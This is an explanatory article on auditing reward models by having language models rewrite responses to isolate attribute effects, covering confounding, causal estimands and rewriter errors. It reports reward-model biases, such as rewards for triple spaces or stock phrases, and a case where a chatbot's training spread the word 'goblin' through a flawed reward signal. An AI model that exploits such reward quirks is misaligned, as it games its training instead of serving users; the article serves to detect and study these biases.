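# Measuring what reward models reward by having language models rewrite responses

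## Reward models, attributes and why comparing averages misleads

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Companies train chatbots to produce responses that score highly, so a property that raises the score tends to become more common in a chatbot's output, whether or not anyone wanted it. The score comes without reasons, but researchers can look for them by having a language model rewrite a response so that one property changes, such as its length or tone. They then score both versions and treat the difference in score as the effect of that property.

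Having a language model rewrite responses is an indirect way to measure what a reward model rewards, and it introduces errors because language models seldom change only what the instruction names. It is still worth doing because the obvious alternative, sorting existing responses by the property and comparing average scores, can give badly wrong answers.

### Where the score comes from

Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: developers attach a small extra layer that turns the language model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. They then train the result on pairs, each made of two responses to the same prompt, of which a human annotator has picked one. Write $R(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired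 comparisons that dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The loss to minimise for each pair is $-\log \sigma(R(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x, y_{\text{rejected}}))$.

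The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of −5.6 means very little on its own. Adding 10 only to the scores for one prompt changes no prediction either, because the training pairs only compare responses to the same prompt. So the formula doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

The preference data also doesn't include the annotators' reasons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from the training data of several widely used open reward models. When only one of the two responses had list-style formatting, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. They may have liked lists, or the people and models that write lists may also write better answers. From the same data, a reward model could learn to reward either lists or better answers.

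Developers use a reward model's scores mainly for reinforcement learning, where a chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this kind of training, takes its scores from the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and subtracts a penalty that grows with response length. Developers also use the scores to choose among several generated responses, keeping the one that scores highest, or to compare chatbots.

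An LLM judge does a similar job to a reward model, but it is a general-purpose language model prompted to choose the better of two responses, and it needs no training on annotators' choices. The judge prompt that Lambert reprints from MT-Bench, an early chatbot evaluation, includes instructions to be impartial and to ignore the order and length of the responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) nevertheless lists a bias towards verbosity among the documented faults of LLM judges. A reward model scores each response, so researchers can measure a property's effect in points, whereas a judge's verdicts on pairs only let them measure whether the property wins more or fewer comparisons. Developers have also started to use judges as reward models, giving them written scoring criteria and training chatbots on their verdicts. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*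 (2026) aims to improve this practice.

### Attributes, and a case with goblins

An attribute is any property of a response that researchers can code as present (1) or absent (0). A short program can check for some attributes, such as a bulleted list or a particular word, but others, such as vagueness or flattery, require a reader's judgement. Whether a response has an attribute may also depend on the prompt. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) point out in *RATE* that a recipe is helpful when the question is about cooking and useless when it is about history.

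OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows what can happen when nobody knows how an attribute affects the score. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and it kept rising in later models. Two thirds of the mentions came from users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of all responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. By then the use of these words had spread to responses without that personality, and OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data.

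The audit found the reward signal responsible, which is what OpenAI needed, but it left open the smaller question of whether the higher scores came from the word "goblin" or from the style that accompanies it. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout than one that doesn't, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Separating the two would require scoring the same output with only the goblin removed.

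### The naive estimator

Comparing averages is the natural first idea. Take a set of prompts and responses, label each response $w_i = 1$ if it has the attribute and $w_i = 0$ if it lacks it, and subtract:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i,y_i)$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of responses that have the attribute and $n_0$ is the number that lack it. Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimator, and they sketch a case where it fails, in which the very negative texts in a collection also tend to have more typos.

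Suppose the responses are film reviews and the attribute is positive sentiment. The reward model scores reviews only on typos, giving −2 to a review that has any and 0 to one that has none. Suppose also that 80% of the negative reviews and 20% of the positive ones have typos.

| Reviews | Share with typos | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20% | 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 |
| Negative | 80% | 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6 |

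The naive estimate is −0.4 − (−1.6) = 1.2, but the true effect is zero, because rewriting any of the negative reviews as positive without changing its typos leaves its score unchanged. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a 1.2-point lead wins about 77% of the time, so anyone relying on the naive estimate would wrongly conclude that the reward model strongly favors positive reviews.

More data does not help, since a million reviews would only bring the estimate closer to 1.2. In this example the naive estimate always equals twice the gap between the two typo rates, so it depends on the collection of reviews and not on how the reward model treats sentiment. The same reward model would give 0 on a collection with equal typo rates, 1.6 on one with rates of 90% and 10%, and −1.2 on one with the original rates swapped.

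Statisticians call this confounding. Typos are a confounder here because they are correlated with the attribute in the data and also affect the score. A confounder can hide a real effect or create the appearance of one. For example, if the reward model adds one point for positive sentiment and subtracts two for typos, and 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones have typos, the average scores are −0.6 for positive reviews and −0.4 for negative ones. The naive estimate of the effect of positive sentiment is then −0.2, when the true effect is +1.

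Someone who knew about the typos could fix this by comparing clean reviews only with clean ones and sloppy reviews only with sloppy ones. In the first version of the example, positive and negative reviews both score 0 when clean and −2 when sloppy, so the effect of sentiment correctly comes out as zero. But this method requires a list of everything in a text that might affect the score, and nobody has such a list for language. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects biases of reward models from earlier work. An analyst might think of some of them, such as length, agreement with the user and the style of particular models, but most would not think of redundant whitespace. Splitting the data also quickly becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no properties already make 1,024 groups, many with hardly any responses.

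Real data has the same problem in a messier form. *Rufus-Air* considered three public datasets as sources of prompts. One of them, Arena Human Preference, had by far the longest responses, and the reward model gave high positive scores to both the chosen and the rejected response in its pairs. This is weak evidence that the reward model favors length, because the datasets also differ in what people asked and which chatbots answered, and scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. Reber and colleagues compared the naive estimator with a rewriting-based method on several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment.

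### The version nobody wrote

Medicine and economics have long faced the question that the naive estimator fails to answer. The standard way to state it is the potential outcomes framework, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) illustrates the problem with a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so a plain comparison of participants with everyone else overstates the programme's effect. Each person has two potential outcomes, one if they enrol and one if they don't, and the effect of the programme on that person is the difference between the two. Only one of them ever happens, so causal inference is a problem of missing data. This is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference.

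Responses work the same way. Each has a version with the attribute, $y(1)$, and a version without it, $y(0)$, alike in every other respect. A negative review in a dataset is a $y(0)$, and its $y(1)$ is a text that nobody wrote. The effect of the attribute for that response is $R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))$, and averaging over responses gives the average treatment effect, or ATE (averaging only over those that have the attribute, or only over those that lack it, gives the ATT and the ATU). In these terms one can see exactly what the naive estimator picks up. With enough data it converges to

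$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0)) \mid w=1]}_{\text{effect of the attribute}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(x,y(0)) \mid w=1] - \mathbb{E}[R(x,y(0)) \mid w=0]}_{\text{gap that was there anyway}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the population the data came from. In the first film example the effect is 0 and the gap is 1.2: strip the positive reviews of their cheerfulness and they would still have fewer typos.

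A trial of job training can enrol people at random, which makes motivated people about equally common in both groups, so the gap due to motivation is zero on average. Typos in existing reviews weren't assigned at random, and reviewers in a bad mood may also have typed badly. We can't observe the same person both with and without the training, but we can edit a review to produce the missing version, and a reward model can score as many versions as we write.

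So researchers give the job to a language model, the rewriter. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o with instructions such as "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change *nothing* else." In one review from their data, the reviewer calls a film the worst movie and says they gave it a 2 out of kindness when it deserved a 1. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" and left the 2 as it was. The result reads oddly, but it comes about as close as one could hope to changing only one attribute. Two rounds of rewriting on 25,000 film reviews cost only about $60.

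With a perfect rewrite, the analyst doesn't need to list confounders, because the original and the rewrite share every other attribute and subtracting their scores cancels the effects of those attributes. For example, if a negative review with typos scores −2 and its positive rewrite with the same typos also scores −2, the difference is zero, which is the correct answer even if the analyst never noticed the typos. In practice, a language model may not leave the typos in.

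### Counterfactual explanations ask something else

Researchers call the two versions of a response a counterfactual pair. The term can be confused with counterfactual explanations, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Such an explanation identifies a small change, ideally the smallest, that would have reversed a particular decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it had the income been £45,000. The applicant can act on this information, but it doesn't give the average effect of income on lending.

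Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to reward models. They take a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scores higher, and have GPT-4o modify each response along 15 attributes to make the winner worse or the loser better. Then they check whether the ranking flips. In their example, the prompt asks for advice about school exams. Making the winning answer vague lowered its score but left it ahead, while making it encourage cheating flipped the ranking.

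Jiang and colleagues count flips over many comparisons to measure how sensitive a reward model is to each attribute. This measure comes closer to an average effect but is not one, because it depends partly on how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by half a point will flip a pair whose scores were 0.2 apart but not a pair whose scores were 3 apart. This dependence is not a problem when the goal is to explain why one response beat another, and Reber and colleagues describe the approach as complementary to theirs.

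Rewriting can also test whether a plausible explanation of a single comparison is correct. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read pairs of responses and propose behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. They tested each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For one common reward model, the score moved in the expected direction in both tests for only about 36% of the proposals. Clumsy rewrites may explain some of the failures, but a success rate this low is a good reason not to trust a person's or a language model's guess about what a reward model rewards.

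## What "the effect of an attribute" means

Suppose someone reports that bulleted lists raise a reward model's scores by half a point. This could mean that responses with lists would lose half a point without them, or that responses without lists would gain half a point from having one. These claims are about different responses, so one can be true while the other is false. The figure also depends on how the rewriter changed the text when it added a list, and on what the prompts asked for.

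### Adding the attribute and removing it

Write $\tau = R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))$ for the effect on a single response, where the capital letters stand for a random prompt and response. Reber and colleagues define three averages of it:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[\tau], \qquad \text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}[\tau \mid W=1], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}[\tau \mid W=0]$$

The ATT is the average treatment effect on the treated, which here means the responses that already have the attribute. It answers how many points they would lose if a rewriter took the attribute out. The ATU, the effect on the untreated, answers how many points the other responses would gain if a rewriter put it in. The ATE covers all responses and is a weighted average of the two. If a share $p$ of the responses has the attribute, then

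$$\text{ATE} = p \cdot \text{ATT} + (1-p) \cdot \text{ATU}$$

If the ATT is 0.2, the ATU is 0.8 and a quarter of the responses have the attribute, the ATE is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65. If three quarters had it instead, the ATE would be 0.35.

A developer considering removing lists from a chatbot's answers needs the ATT, while one worried that training will lead the chatbot to add lists needs the ATU.

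Reber and colleagues say there is no general reason to expect these averages to agree, and note that human preferences are often asymmetric too, citing Kahneman and Tversky's work on gains and losses. The analogy is loose because a person who loses £10 knows they had it before, while a reward model scores a finished text without information about which version came first. For any one response, $\tau$ is therefore the same number whether the rewriter added the attribute or removed it. The ATT and the ATU differ because they average over different responses.

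For example, suppose a list adds 2 points to the score of an answer to a how-to question and takes 0.5 points off any other answer. Suppose also that 80% of the responses with lists answer how-to questions, compared with 10% of the responses without lists. The ATT is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the ATU is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.25. So lists raise the average score of the responses that have them, but adding lists to the other responses would slightly lower their average score. If a fifth of all responses have lists, the ATE is 0.1, so it would be easy to conclude wrongly that lists barely affect the score.

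Some studies measure only one of the two directions. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose attributes that a reward model might wrongly favor, then tested the proposals by rewriting responses. Their reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which is closely related to the one behind *Rufus-Air*. Most of the 17 attributes in their final test were rare in the original responses, so they used the originals as the versions without the attribute and rewrote them only to add it. Their results for these attributes are close to ATUs.

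### The instruction defines the attribute

The formulas assume that $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ exist, but for an attribute such as helpfulness, a researcher first has to define them. Reber and colleagues compare two possible instructions. One is "Rewrite this response to be more helpful", and the other adds "providing additional relevant information or clarification". A rewriter could follow the first by correcting a mistake, cutting a rambling introduction or giving a more direct answer. The second will nearly always make the response longer. Two studies that each used one of these instructions would both report an effect of helpfulness, but they would have scored different texts.

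Reber and colleagues cite *Does Water Kill?* (2016), an article by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán about the same problem in medicine. Lundberg's *Versions of Treatment* (2019) goes through the article's central example, the London cholera epidemic of 1854, when John Snow concluded that the water was killing people. The question "Does drinking water kill?" is too vague to answer. Lundberg narrows it in steps to whether drinking a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September, without rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts, kills people compared with drinking only from other pumps. Hernán recommends adding details "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

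*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* notes that people can lose weight through exercise, diet, depression, cancer or amputation, so "the effect of weight loss" on health could be almost anything. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* makes a related point about breastfeeding. Mothers who start may stop within weeks or continue for months, and may also give other milk. If researchers assigned mothers to start, the mix of these patterns might differ from that among mothers who chose to, and so might the babies' weight. Similarly, the helpfulness that GPT-4o adds on request may differ from the helpfulness that a chatbot develops in training, and the two may earn different scores.

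Not everyone accepts that an effect needs a specified intervention. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describes a framework in which causal relations exist whether or not anyone intervenes, and manipulation is only a convenient way to learn about them. As Lundberg presents this view, a causal question is vague only if the diagram of causes behind it is not precise enough. The disagreement makes little practical difference for reward models, because they score texts, and two equally helpful texts can get different scores. On either view, "the effect of helpfulness" has no single value until somebody specifies which helpful text replaces which unhelpful one.

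Wang and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They gave the same instructions to three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and measured the effect separately for each.

| Attribute to add | Effect with each of the three rewriters |
|---|---|
| Ends with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!" | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 |
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 |
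| Vocabulary and concepts from cognitive psychology | +2.22, +0.42, +0.24 |
| Long, multi-sentence bullets or paragraphs | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 |

The three rewriters give similar estimates for the effect of ending a response with "Hope this helps!", which can be done in only one way. Long bullets can be written in many ways, and the largest estimate of their effect is more than twenty times the smallest. Some of that spread may come from unrequested changes, but an instruction this loose would produce different texts even from three careful human editors.

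An instruction can also mean different things for different responses. For a film review, negative sentiment is an unfavorable opinion. Reber and colleagues also had GPT-4o change the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. One response listed what a criminal justice degree is able to do for a student, and GPT-4o made it negative by changing "able" to "unable". Its score from ArmoRM, another public reward model, fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The drop may well be a penalty for a useless or false answer, but the average still counts it as an effect of sentiment.

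Some texts have no sensible counterfactual. When a user asked how to fold clothes uniformly, the assistant asked whether they wanted the clothes to be the same size or perfectly square. This question has no sentiment to reverse, and after two rewrites it was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and they use only datasets where the attribute makes sense throughout. They also recommend generating some rewrites, reading them, making the instructions more specific, and repeating the process. Researchers should judge the rewrites without looking at the scores, or they may choose the definition that gives the effect they expected.

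### Graded attributes and perceived attributes

Length, complexity and politeness come in degrees, so coding them as 0 or 1 also requires choosing a cutoff. Lundberg gives the example of studying the effect of overwork on wages by counting anyone who works more than 50 hours a week as overworked. Someone who works 51 hours and someone who works 80 are then treated as the same, and the estimated effect is an average that depends on how many people work each number of hours.

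A rewriting study often leaves the size of the change to the rewriter. Reber and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4o to make answers "longer" or "shorter" without saying by how much. If a reward model adds one point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing after that, expanding a 100-word answer to 210 words raises its reward by 1.1 points, and expanding it to 400 words raises it by 2 points. A study that codes responses above 200 words as long would count both rewrites as the same change from short to long. A study of length should therefore report how many words the rewrites added, and preferably the effect at several lengths.

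The code 0 can also mean either that something is absent or that its opposite is present. In the sentiment experiments, 0 means negative, so the effect is that of going from a bad review to a good one, and it would probably be smaller if measured from a neutral review. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which measures effects on individual restaurant reviews as well as average effects, separates these cases by coding each aspect of a meal as positive, negative or not mentioned.

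Even with a clear definition, the writer and the reader may disagree about whether a text has the attribute. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) illustrate this by asking whether angrier social media posts get more attention. Researchers can't observe a post's anger directly, so they have to infer it from the words, and mistakes in that inference distort the estimated effect. Matching posts doesn't solve the problem, because if the words determine how angry a post is, no dataset can contain an angry post and a calm post with the same words. Gui and Veitch (2023) worked on this difficulty.

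Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the effect of whatever a language model does to a post when told to make it angrier, instead of the effect of anger itself. If the model changes the anger faithfully and preserves everything else, the two effects are about the same. All rewriting studies of reward models make this substitution, explicitly or not. They measure the effect of an instruction as carried out by one particular rewriter, and a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about the effect of the attribute.

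The sentiment the study assigns to a rewrite can differ from the sentiment readers perceive, as in one film review that GPT-4o rewrote. The original reviewer expected the cast's acting instructors to break in and apologize for the performances. In the positive version, the reviewer is amazed that the instructors "could have crafted such unique performances". The study codes this as positive because GPT-4o was told to make it positive, but many readers would take it as sarcasm. The reader's impression is probably more useful for explaining a reward model, because the model learned from the choices of annotators, who could react only to what they noticed.

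A simple way to check whether a rewrite has the attribute is to ask a separate reader. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for this, and for 16 of their 17 attributes it found the attribute in more than 90% of the rewrites. The exception was long, multi-sentence bullets, which it found in 77% of the rewrites but also in 30% of the original responses. On net, rewriting added this attribute in only about half of the pairs, so the average difference in score mixes pairs where the attribute was added with pairs where it wasn't.

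### What the attribute brings with it

Suppose a rewriter adds a worked example to an explanation, and the explanation becomes 60 words longer. The reward model gives 0.5 points for a worked example and 0.1 points for every 20 extra words. The total effect of adding the example is 0.8 points, because the extra length comes with it. The direct effect, with the length held fixed, is 0.5 points. If $m$ is the length and $M(w)$ is the length that a response naturally has with or without the example, the two are

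$$\text{total} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1, M(1))) - R(X, Y(0, M(0)))\big]$$

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1, m)) - R(X, Y(0, m))\big]$$

Reber and colleagues define the effect of an attribute by comparing two versions of a response that are identical except for that attribute, which makes it a direct effect. Their more specific instruction for helpfulness would in practice measure something closer to a total effect, because adding information also adds words.

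The direct effect also has problems. To keep the length fixed, the rewriter must cut 60 words from somewhere else, so the result depends on which words it cuts. If worked examples only help in long answers, the direct effect also depends on the length the researcher fixes. And some attributes cannot change while everything else stays the same.

Which effect is more useful depends on the purpose. When a chatbot in training adds worked examples, its responses also get longer, so the total effect better predicts what training will encourage. A developer who wants to know whether correcting for length would be enough to fix a reward model needs the direct effect.

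Researchers make this choice, knowingly or not, when they write the rewriter's instructions. Wang and colleagues' prompt has a slot listing what must stay the same, which by default is the response's style, tone and approximate length. For tests of formatting, they added the factual content and all other formatting. For a test of invented details, they added whether the response refuses the user's request. Without that addition, a rewriter could add invented details to a refusal by turning it into an answer, and the measured effect would include the change in reward from answering instead of refusing.

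### The prompts matter

Each average in this section is taken over a particular set of prompts, and a different set can give a different result for the same reward model. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of seven formatting habits on Skywork-V2-8B using two sets of prompts. The first was a random sample of 512 prompts from a broad mixture of public datasets. The second contained 64 artificial prompts in which users ask how to do an everyday task.

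| Format | Broad mixture | How-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Bold text | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 |
| Links | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Emojis | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

On the broad mixture, lists make no measurable difference. On how-to prompts they add 2.30 points, so under the Bradley–Terry formula, adding a list to one of two evenly matched responses makes it win about 91% of the time. This preference may be reasonable, since instructions are often easier to follow as a list. An auditor who had tested only the broad mixture would have missed it. The near-zero average also doesn't show that lists are neutral on the remaining prompts. If a tenth of the broad mixture were how-to questions with the same effect, lists would have to lower the reward on the other prompts by about 0.23 points on average to bring the overall average down to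 0.02.

The differences between topics can be larger still. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B often gives higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. The effect was +2.37 when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory and +2.31 when they asked about the model's consciousness, but −2.20 for questions about Python code and −3.68 for drafts of workplace emails. Of the 20 topics they measured, 13 had positive estimates and seven had negative ones. The unweighted average of +0.07 is almost useless for describing this attribute's effect, so the estimates for individual topics are the main result.

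Claims about reward models in general therefore need care. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many widely used preference models, as well as GPT-4 and human evaluators, are strongly biased towards lists, links, bold text and emojis. But in both of Wang and colleagues' sets of prompts, emojis lowered Skywork-V2-8B's scores. Both findings can be right, because the studies used different reward models and prompts. For a developer, the most relevant prompts are those the chatbot will be trained on, paired with responses like its own.

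### Points, standard deviations and wins

The simplest scale is the mean difference in points. Differences can be averaged across prompts because both versions in a pair answer the same prompt, but they can't be compared directly between reward models, which score on different scales. In Reber and colleagues' published examples, ArmoRM scores answers to everyday questions between about 0.08 and 0.17, while FsfairX scores film reviews between −7.6 and −5.1. An effect of 0.1 points would be very large for ArmoRM but very small for FsfairX.

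To compare reward models, Reber and colleagues therefore report a standardised difference, Cohen's $d$, which divides the mean difference by a standard deviation of the scores. This removes the units but makes the result depend on how varied the responses are. An effect of 0.5 points gives $d = 0.5$ on a collection where the scores have a standard deviation of 1, but $d = 0.2$ on a more varied collection where the standard deviation is 2.5, although the effect in points is the same.

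The third common scale is the win rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the attribute gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. It needs no units, and it also works for LLM judges. It ignores the size of each difference, however, so it can disagree with the mean even about the direction of an effect:

| Differences in ten pairs | Mean difference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at −0.1 and one at +2.9 | +0.2 | 10% |
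| Ten at +0.2 | +0.2 | 100% |
| Nine at +0.1 and one at −2.9 | −0.2 | 90% |

In the first row, the attribute slightly lowers the score in almost every pair and raises it a great deal in one. That one pair could be an important discovery or a failed rewrite, and the only way to find out is to read it. A developer who uses the reward model to pick the better of two responses would get the one without the attribute nine times out of ten. The rare large gain might matter more to a developer who trains a chatbot on the scores themselves.

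Wang and colleagues use both scales to define a bias. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model's mean difference is above zero and an LLM judge's win rate is below 50%. They had little choice, because the judge gives no points. But a reward model with the differences in the first row would meet the first condition, and a judge that always chose the version without the attribute would meet the second. The attribute would then count as a bias even though the reward model and the judge agree on nine pairs out of ten. Reporting the reward model's win rate next to its mean would reveal such cases.

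The win rate is also easy to confuse with the probability from the Bradley–Terry formula. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests whether reward models favor responses that contain the keyword "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini wrote two responses with similar content, one with the keyword and one without. Because it wrote both from scratch, they may differ in other ways too. One reward model gave the responses with the keyword an average score of 5.84 and the others 5.23, and it scored the response with the keyword higher in 76.9% of the pairs, which is the win rate. For a lead of 0.61 points, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a chance of about 65% that a human annotator would choose the higher-scoring response. If the lead had been exactly 0.61 points in every pair, the win rate would have been 100%, but the predicted chance would still have been about 65%.

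## What a single rewrite changes besides the attribute

Rewriters usually change more than the attribute, and the other changes can also affect the score. A study that scores each response before and after one rewrite will count their effect as part of the attribute's, whether it reports the difference in points, standard deviations or win rates. The size of the error depends partly on how many responses had the attribute to begin with.

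### From a label to a pair of scores

The procedure starts by labelling each response as having the attribute or lacking it. HelpSteer, one of the datasets that Reber and colleagues used, includes human ratings of helpfulness and complexity. If a dataset has no labels, a classifier can supply them.

The rewriter receives the response and an instruction to switch the attribute. For sentiment, the instruction was "Adjust this response so it's {W}, but change *nothing* else", with the desired sentiment in place of {W}. GPT-4o received the response but not the user's prompt. Reber and colleagues say that leaving out the prompt may not matter for sentiment or length but could for helpfulness.

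Researchers then have to read the rewrites, which often leads them to add an instruction. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often answered responses that were phrased as questions, so they added the warning "If the above answer is phrased as a question do not answer it." They also found that models with safety training are reluctant to make a text less helpful. Other researchers spell out what "nothing else" covers. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate LLM judges, tells its rewriter to shorten Yelp reviews but "Keep every fact, number, name and claim".

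Researchers automate some of the checking because 25,000 rewrites are too many to read by hand. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects any rewrite that is empty or identical to the original. In structured domains, it also rejects any that drops a number, since a lost number could break an equation or a test case. Such rules catch only gross failures. Language models can look for subtler ones, but they miss a lot. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested four models on passages with an altered qualifier, such as "always" in place of "often". They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it was the only edit. With a checklist, three of the four approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80. In work by He and colleagues, two models grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 for how minimal the edit is. One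 of them, GPT-5 mini, also wrote the rewrites.

Finally, the reward model scores both versions. Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for the text that the rewriter returns when told to give response $y$ the attribute value $w$. A response that starts with the value $w$ is rewritten as $y' = \text{Re}(y, 1-w)$, and the difference in score is

$$\tilde\tau = R(x, y) - R(x, y') \;\;\text{(attribute removed)} \qquad\qquad \tilde\tau = R(x, y') - R(x, y) \;\;\text{(attribute added)}$$

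The single-rewrite estimator is the average of these differences. Each difference compares an original response with a language model's rewrite of it. The original has the attribute in the first case and lacks it in the second.

### The rewrite error

Reber and colleagues define the rewrite error as the score of the actual rewrite minus the score that the perfect counterfactual would have received:

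$$\varepsilon = R(x, \text{Re}(y, w)) - R(x, y(w))$$

In the film example, the reward model subtracts two points for typos. A rewriter that corrects the typos while making a review positive raises the score by two points too many, so $\varepsilon = 2$. If the reward model ignored typos, the same correction would give $\varepsilon = 0$. The error depends on both the rewriter and the reward model, so a rewriter that works well for auditing one reward model may work badly for another.

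Researchers can't observe $\varepsilon$ directly, because calculating it requires the perfect counterfactual, which they don't have. They can get around this with code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in working solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. They found that unnecessary edits were widespread even in strong models such as GPT-5.5. A film review has no known smallest edit that makes it positive, so researchers have to look for unrequested changes in other ways.

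### What rewriters change unasked

The simplest unrequested changes are corrections. When told to lengthen an answer from ELI5, a dataset of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o also corrected the typo "form" to "from". When told to shorten a film review, it also removed the HTML tags for line breaks. The corrections can be incomplete. In one review that Reber and colleagues had filled with typos for a test, GPT-4o cleaned up the sentence it had to change and left the rest garbled.

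Rewriters also tidy the layout. Another ELI5 answer begins "Pros for ssd's:" and runs its points together with hyphens. GPT-4o's longer version corrects this to "SSDs" and starts each point with a short heading, followed by an explanation. ArmoRM's score rose from 0.134 to 0.174, and the single-rewrite estimator counts all of that rise as an effect of length.

Changes to the prose are harder to spot, since no single one looks like a mistake. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes them to training. Language models learn to predict likely text, so they tend to make writing more fluent even when asked only to fix errors. Newer models do this too. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories under three instructions, and measured 13 features of style. When asked to improve the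 stories, all three models shifted each of the 13 features in the same direction. They used fewer contractions, function words and first-person pronouns, longer words, and a more varied vocabulary. The pattern also held when they were asked only to rewrite. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% but did not reverse them. It limited added flourishes more than it limited the removal of contractions and pronouns.

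None of van Nuenen's instructions told the models to change nothing else, so the results probably overstate what a careful rewriting study would see. The same caution applies to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which reports that even "minimal" edits to student essays increased adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%. The instruction for these edits was to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which hardly asks for a minimal edit. When asked only to revise the grammar, GPT-5 mini shifted the essays' meaning by 0.05 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.24 for the "minimal" edits. A narrow instruction evidently helps a great deal, though grammar edits are easier to confine than changes to a text's tone.

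Length often changes too. Models that rewrote arguments for *CLEAR* (2025) shortened them by 5% to 37% on average. If a reward model's score depends on length, such changes can confound a study of another attribute. But in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), paraphrasing lengthened passages of about 40 and 55 words by only one or two words on average, and human reviewers judged 56 of 60 pairs equivalent in meaning and the other four only slightly different. Short passages give a rewriter less to change, whereas chatbot responses often run to several hundred words.

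The worst failures occur when the rewriter replies to the text instead of rewriting it. In one HH-RLHF conversation, the assistant asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. When told to make this question positive, GPT-4o wrote "Certainly!" and explained that Task Rabbit connects people who need help with various tasks. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The estimator counts this increase as an effect of positive sentiment, but the likelier cause is that the rewrite answers a question the original left unanswered.

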